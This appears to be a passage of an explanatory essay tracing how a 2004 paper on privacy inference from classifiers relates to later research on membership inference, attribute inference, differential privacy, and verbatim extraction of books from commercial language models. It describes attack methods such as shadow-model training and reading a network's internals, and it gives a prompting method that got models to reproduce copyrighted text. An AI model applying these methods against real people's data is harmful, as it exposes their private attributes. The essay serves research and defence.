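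According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a harmless-looking prediction is most likely to expose something else when the attacker has labelled data and when the sensitive attribute is highly correlated with what the model predicts. These conditions fit Definition 1 well.

Many studies report only how accurately an attacker can infer the attribute. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, says that researchers must also compare this accuracy with what an attacker could achieve from the frequency of each category and from related attributes. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), for example, tested five models that turn a brain scan into a list of numbers. A simple classifier could tell a person's sex from those numbers with a balanced accuracy of 68% to 95%, where blind guessing scores 50%, although nobody had trained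 the models for that purpose. The numbers are computed from the scan, just as *C*(*P*) is computed from *P*. If a hospital shares only the numbers, all of the accuracy above 50% may be a loss of privacy, but an attacker who already has the scan, and enough labelled scans to learn from, gains nothing from the numbers.

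## Did the paper foresee that models leak their training data?

Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton end their paper with two problems they had not solved. One is whether someone who knows a classifier's output can infer the sensitive data it took as an input. The other is the harm people may suffer because their own records were in the training data.

The 2004 paper mentions two problems that each later grew into a field of research. In attribute inference, someone uses a model to infer a hidden attribute of a person whose other attributes are known. In membership inference, they use a model to tell whether a given record was in its training data. The paper offers no method or result for either problem. It also did not predict the later finding that ordinary models often behave differently on the records used to train them, and that outsiders can detect this.

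### Harm from a pattern and harm from taking part

Suppose a hospital publishes a model showing that smokers in a mining town often have a lung disease. An insurer can apply this to Anna, who smokes and lives there, even if she has never been a patient at the hospital. Withholding her record would not have prevented this harm, because the harm comes from a pattern among smokers in the town.

Now suppose that all the patients in the training data had the disease, and that the insurer can tell from the model's answers that Anna's record was among them. The insurer then knows Anna's diagnosis, which it would not have learned this way if her record had been left out.

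One can separate the two harms by measuring an adversary's accuracy about a person three times: without the model, with a model trained only on other people's records, and with a model trained on that person's record too. The first increase in accuracy is the harm from the pattern, and any further increase is the harm from taking part. The 2004 test compares only accuracy with and without the model, so it measures the harm from the pattern for people outside the training data, but only the sum of the two harms for people in it.

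### Detecting who was in the data

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known early study of membership inference. Its attacker has someone's complete record and black-box access to a model. The attacker trains several imitations of the model on similar data. Since the attacker knows which records went into each imitation, it can train another classifier to distinguish answers about training records from answers about new ones. It then applies this classifier to the real model's answer about the person's record to infer whether the model was trained on it.

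Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on models they trained on 10,000 shopping records using Google's and Amazon's online services. Its median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on Texas hospital records was over 70%.

These models returned a probability for every category, whereas the black box in the 2004 paper returns only the category. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* reports further tests in which hiding the probabilities reduced the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66% on shopping data and from 83% to 73% on hospital data. The attack still worked because the models made different kinds of mistakes on training records and on new ones. A common cause is overfitting, where a model fits its training records much better than new cases. Training methods that discourage overfitting reduced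 the attack's accuracy on the hospital model to 66% without making the model less accurate. Reducing it further, to 52%, also lowered the model's own accuracy from 55% to 35%.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits the harm from having one's record included in a dataset. It adds random noise to a calculation so that every possible result is almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most *e*^ε, and the publisher chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an attacker who thought it 50% likely that someone's record was in the data can become at most 52.5% sure. If ε is 1, the attacker can become at most 73% sure.

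For example, suppose 400 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a disease, and the hospital wants to publish that count. With ε at 0.1, it adds random noise, typically about 10 in either direction, and might announce 391. One patient can change the true count by only 1, so the noise hides each patient's contribution. But everyone still learns that about 40% of the patients have the disease.

In *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2018), Cormode used this to infer private facts from differentially private data. Cormode had presented the work at KDD in 2011, seven years after Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton presented theirs there. One experiment used a census-like survey of 30,718 adults. The attacker asks for counts, such as how many married people work more than 60 hours a week, and receives noisy answers. The attacker then uses these to build a naive Bayes classifier that predicts a person's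 marital status or occupation from their other survey responses.

Always guessing the most common of the seven marital statuses would be right 45% of the time. The classifier predicted the marital status of over 8,000 people, a quarter of the survey, with more than 80% confidence. In some experiments, its accuracy on such confident predictions reached 85%. Adding more noise reduced the accuracy only gradually. The classifier also did about as well on people whose records Cormode had left out of the counts, so staying out of the survey would not have protected them.

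The guarantee of differential privacy held throughout. It protects people from the consequences of contributing their own records, but it doesn't limit what others can infer about them from patterns in everyone else's records.

Cormode nevertheless counts the result as a disclosure, under a definition that the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977. By this definition, a disclosure takes place if a published statistic lets someone determine a value "more accurately than without access to" the statistic. The idea of comparing what people can infer with and without a release is therefore 27 years older than the 2004 paper. Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton applied it to classifiers, specifying the number of labelled examples the adversary has and a margin for the gain in accuracy.

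Researchers disagree about whether inference from a pattern is a privacy problem. Shokri and colleagues point out that a rule against all such inference would exclude every useful model, and that a model's creator can't prevent it because the pattern holds whether or not any particular person took part. They therefore studied only the harm to people in the training data. But Cormode argues that an attacker who has learned someone's secret doesn't care whether that person contributed to the study. The margin in Definition 1 avoids that impossible rule by letting a publisher accept small gains and refuse large ones, though someone still has to decide where to set the limit.

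### Attacks and imputation

In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied a case very similar to the first of the two problems in the 2004 paper's conclusion. Their model recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin from patients' details, including genetic markers. They showed that someone who knew a patient's dose and some other details could infer the markers. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, this was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients outside it.

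The attacker may not have needed the model. Statisticians have long used general patterns in other data to fill gaps in people's records, a method called imputation. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared this method with attacks that use a model.

In "Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?" (2022), Jayaraman and Evans trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone. One of the network's inputs was whether the patient was Hispanic, as about 28% were, and this was the sensitive attribute. The attacker knew everything except ethnicity about 10,000 patients from the training data, including their surgery, and had to pick the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. The attacker also had 50, 500 or 5,000 complete records of other patients.

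For imputation, the attacker used only these other records. In the black-box attack, it also entered "Hispanic" for each patient and noted how confident the network was in the surgery that the patient had really had. In the attack on the model's internals, it found the ten artificial neurons whose activity was most closely related to ethnicity and read their values for each patient. This table gives the share of the 100 chosen patients who were in fact Hispanic, with both attacks also making use of imputation:

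| Complete records the attacker has | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, neither kind of access made a difference larger than the margin of error, but an attacker with 50 records did much better with access to the model's internals. This is what one would expect from Definition 1, where a published model is most useful to an adversary with few labelled examples.

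In the last row, black-box access to the model raised the attacker's success from 24% to 33%, which is more than the margin of error. But the attacker who imputed from 50 records without the model did worse than one choosing patients at random, who would have been right 28% of the time. Compared with random choice, the best option available without the model, the gain was about 5 percentage points instead of 9.

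The attacker gained much more from the model's internals, which supports the 2004 paper's warning that an open model may reveal more than a black box. In a second experiment, on census data, the attacker looked for people of Asian race, who made up about 6% of the records. With 500 complete records, imputation was right 25% of the time, the black-box attack 27% and the attack on the internals 85%.

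Jayaraman and Evans then tested whether these gains came from patterns in the data or from people's own records being included in it. They removed the records of the patients whom the attack on the internals had exposed but imputation had missed, about 39 on average, and retrained the network. About 23 of these patients were still exposed. Training with differential privacy, at ε = 1, didn't help either. The attack on the internals was then correct for 49% of the patients it picked from the training data and 48% of those it picked from outside, so being in the training data made almost no difference. Training with differential privacy also cut the network's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, although it didn't reduce accuracy on the census data.

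Jayaraman and Evans conclude that a published model adds no risk where the patterns are already public and the attacker can use imputation, but they consider the attacks a real threat where the patterns are not public. Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton similarly held that harm depends on what the insurer already knows.

### Imputation as a standard for defences

Kabir, Sultana and colleagues argue in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (USENIX Security 2026) that a good defence should leave an attacker who has the model no better off than one who relies on imputation.

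They found that a person is easiest to expose when most similar people share the same sensitive value, such as being married. They could predict from the data alone, without training a model, which records an attack would get right, with 88% to 99% accuracy. Their defence balances the training data so that each sensitive value has as many easily exposed records as other records. It then trains several models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions by voting.

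The attack in the table below needs a model to return only a category, like the black box in the 2004 paper. The attacker tries every possible sensitive value for each person and looks for cases where only one value produces the known outcome. The attacker then trains a classifier on these cases to predict the sensitive value for everyone else.

| Data and sensitive attribute | Imputation | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Model's accuracy before and after defence |
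|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census 2019, marital status | 65.8% | 69.8% | 64.9% | 79.4%, 76.4% |
| Adult census, marital status | 66.3% | 70.6% | 65.8% | 84.5%, 79.1% |
| Texas hospitals, sex | 69.0% | 70.4% | 55.3% | 80.5%, 76.1% |

In the first row, the attack against the defended model was right only 35.1% of the time. The 64.9% is the accuracy the attacker would get by reversing every guess.

The defence meets the target in all three cases, but even without it, an attacker using the model did only 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points better than imputation. Models trained without the sensitive attribute were also more accurate than the defended models in all three cases, scoring 78.5%, 82.0% and 76.6%. Kabir and colleagues answer that removing the attribute is not always feasible.

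Their target is also weaker than the 2004 test. Algorithm 1 gives the adversary both its own examples and the model's answers, and an attack that does no better than imputation may still add something when combined with it. Kabir and colleagues report one such combined attack, on the 2019 census data. It was right 64.4% of the time without the defence and 64.0% with it, compared with 64.1% for imputation alone, so the combination added almost nothing in this case.

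### Language models and the sceptical view

Large language models provide much more direct evidence that models can reproduce their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. They then calculated how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long, near-verbatim passages.

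Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, complied with these plain requests and, in single runs, reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. General patterns in English prose can't account for that, so the text must have been in the training data. But most runs with the eleven copyrighted books in the study yielded 10% or less of the book, and the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised.

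In the same period, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argued in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that most attacks are less effective in practice than the literature suggests. The paper reasons from definitions and earlier studies and reports no new experiments. In its main example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's record was in a model's training data. If the data cover only part of the population, a matching record may belong to someone else with Neil's age, job and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny being included. If the data cover everyone, Alice learns nothing from finding that Neil is included. In that case, she can infer his income only if everyone who matches his description has a similar income.

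This argument treats privacy as violated only if Alice can be certain. The 2004 paper rightly counts probable guesses too. Suppose that 1% of a town's residents attend a clinic, that five residents fit Neil's description, and that Alice finds exactly one matching record in the clinic's data. Neil can still deny being a patient, but the probability that he is one has risen from 1% to 20%, which is enough for an insurer to charge him more.

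Domingo-Ferrer's argument is stronger for text. Someone who asks a language model for private information has no original to compare with the answer, so can't easily tell a memorised fact from an invention. Ahmed and colleagues could measure their success because they had the books. Domingo-Ferrer also cites a 2024 study in which membership inference on a language model's initial training data was barely better than guessing, although models were far more vulnerable where developers had trained them further on a smaller dataset.

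The two papers are compatible because Ahmed and colleagues measured how much of a known, published text a model can reproduce, while Domingo-Ferrer asked whether an attacker could draw a firm conclusion about a particular person. Neither paper reports how often current language models reveal private facts. By the 2004 paper's standard, reproducing a published novel isn't a privacy violation, since anyone can read the book without the model. Reproducing a private letter or a medical note would be a serious violation.

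### Foresight without much influence

The 2004 paper resembles this later work but did not necessarily lead to it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* does not cite it. Neither do Jayaraman and Evans, Domingo-Ferrer, or Kabir and colleagues, even though one of Kabir's co-authors, Ninghui Li, works at Purdue, where Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton wrote the paper.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* cites a 2008 paper by Vaidya, Kantarcioglu and Clifton, on building naive Bayes classifiers with secure multiparty computation, as one of several examples of methods whose finished models are "as vulnerable to inference attacks as any conventionally trained model". Kantarcioglu and Clifton had based their 2004 paper with Jin on much the same observation.

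The comparison with imputation can be traced through earlier work. Jayaraman and Evans credit Cormode with the point that inference from a pattern can be a privacy risk, and Cormode took the definition of disclosure from Dalenius.

The 2004 paper had more direct successors. Friedman, Wolff and Schuster discuss it in their work on *k*-anonymous models. In 2009 Kantarcioglu, with Jack Lindamood, Raymond Heatherly and Bhavani Thuraisingham, published *Inferring Private Information Using Social Network Data*. They used learning algorithms to predict people's undisclosed traits from what those people and their friends had posted, and tested how far removing some of those details or friendship links would prevent this.
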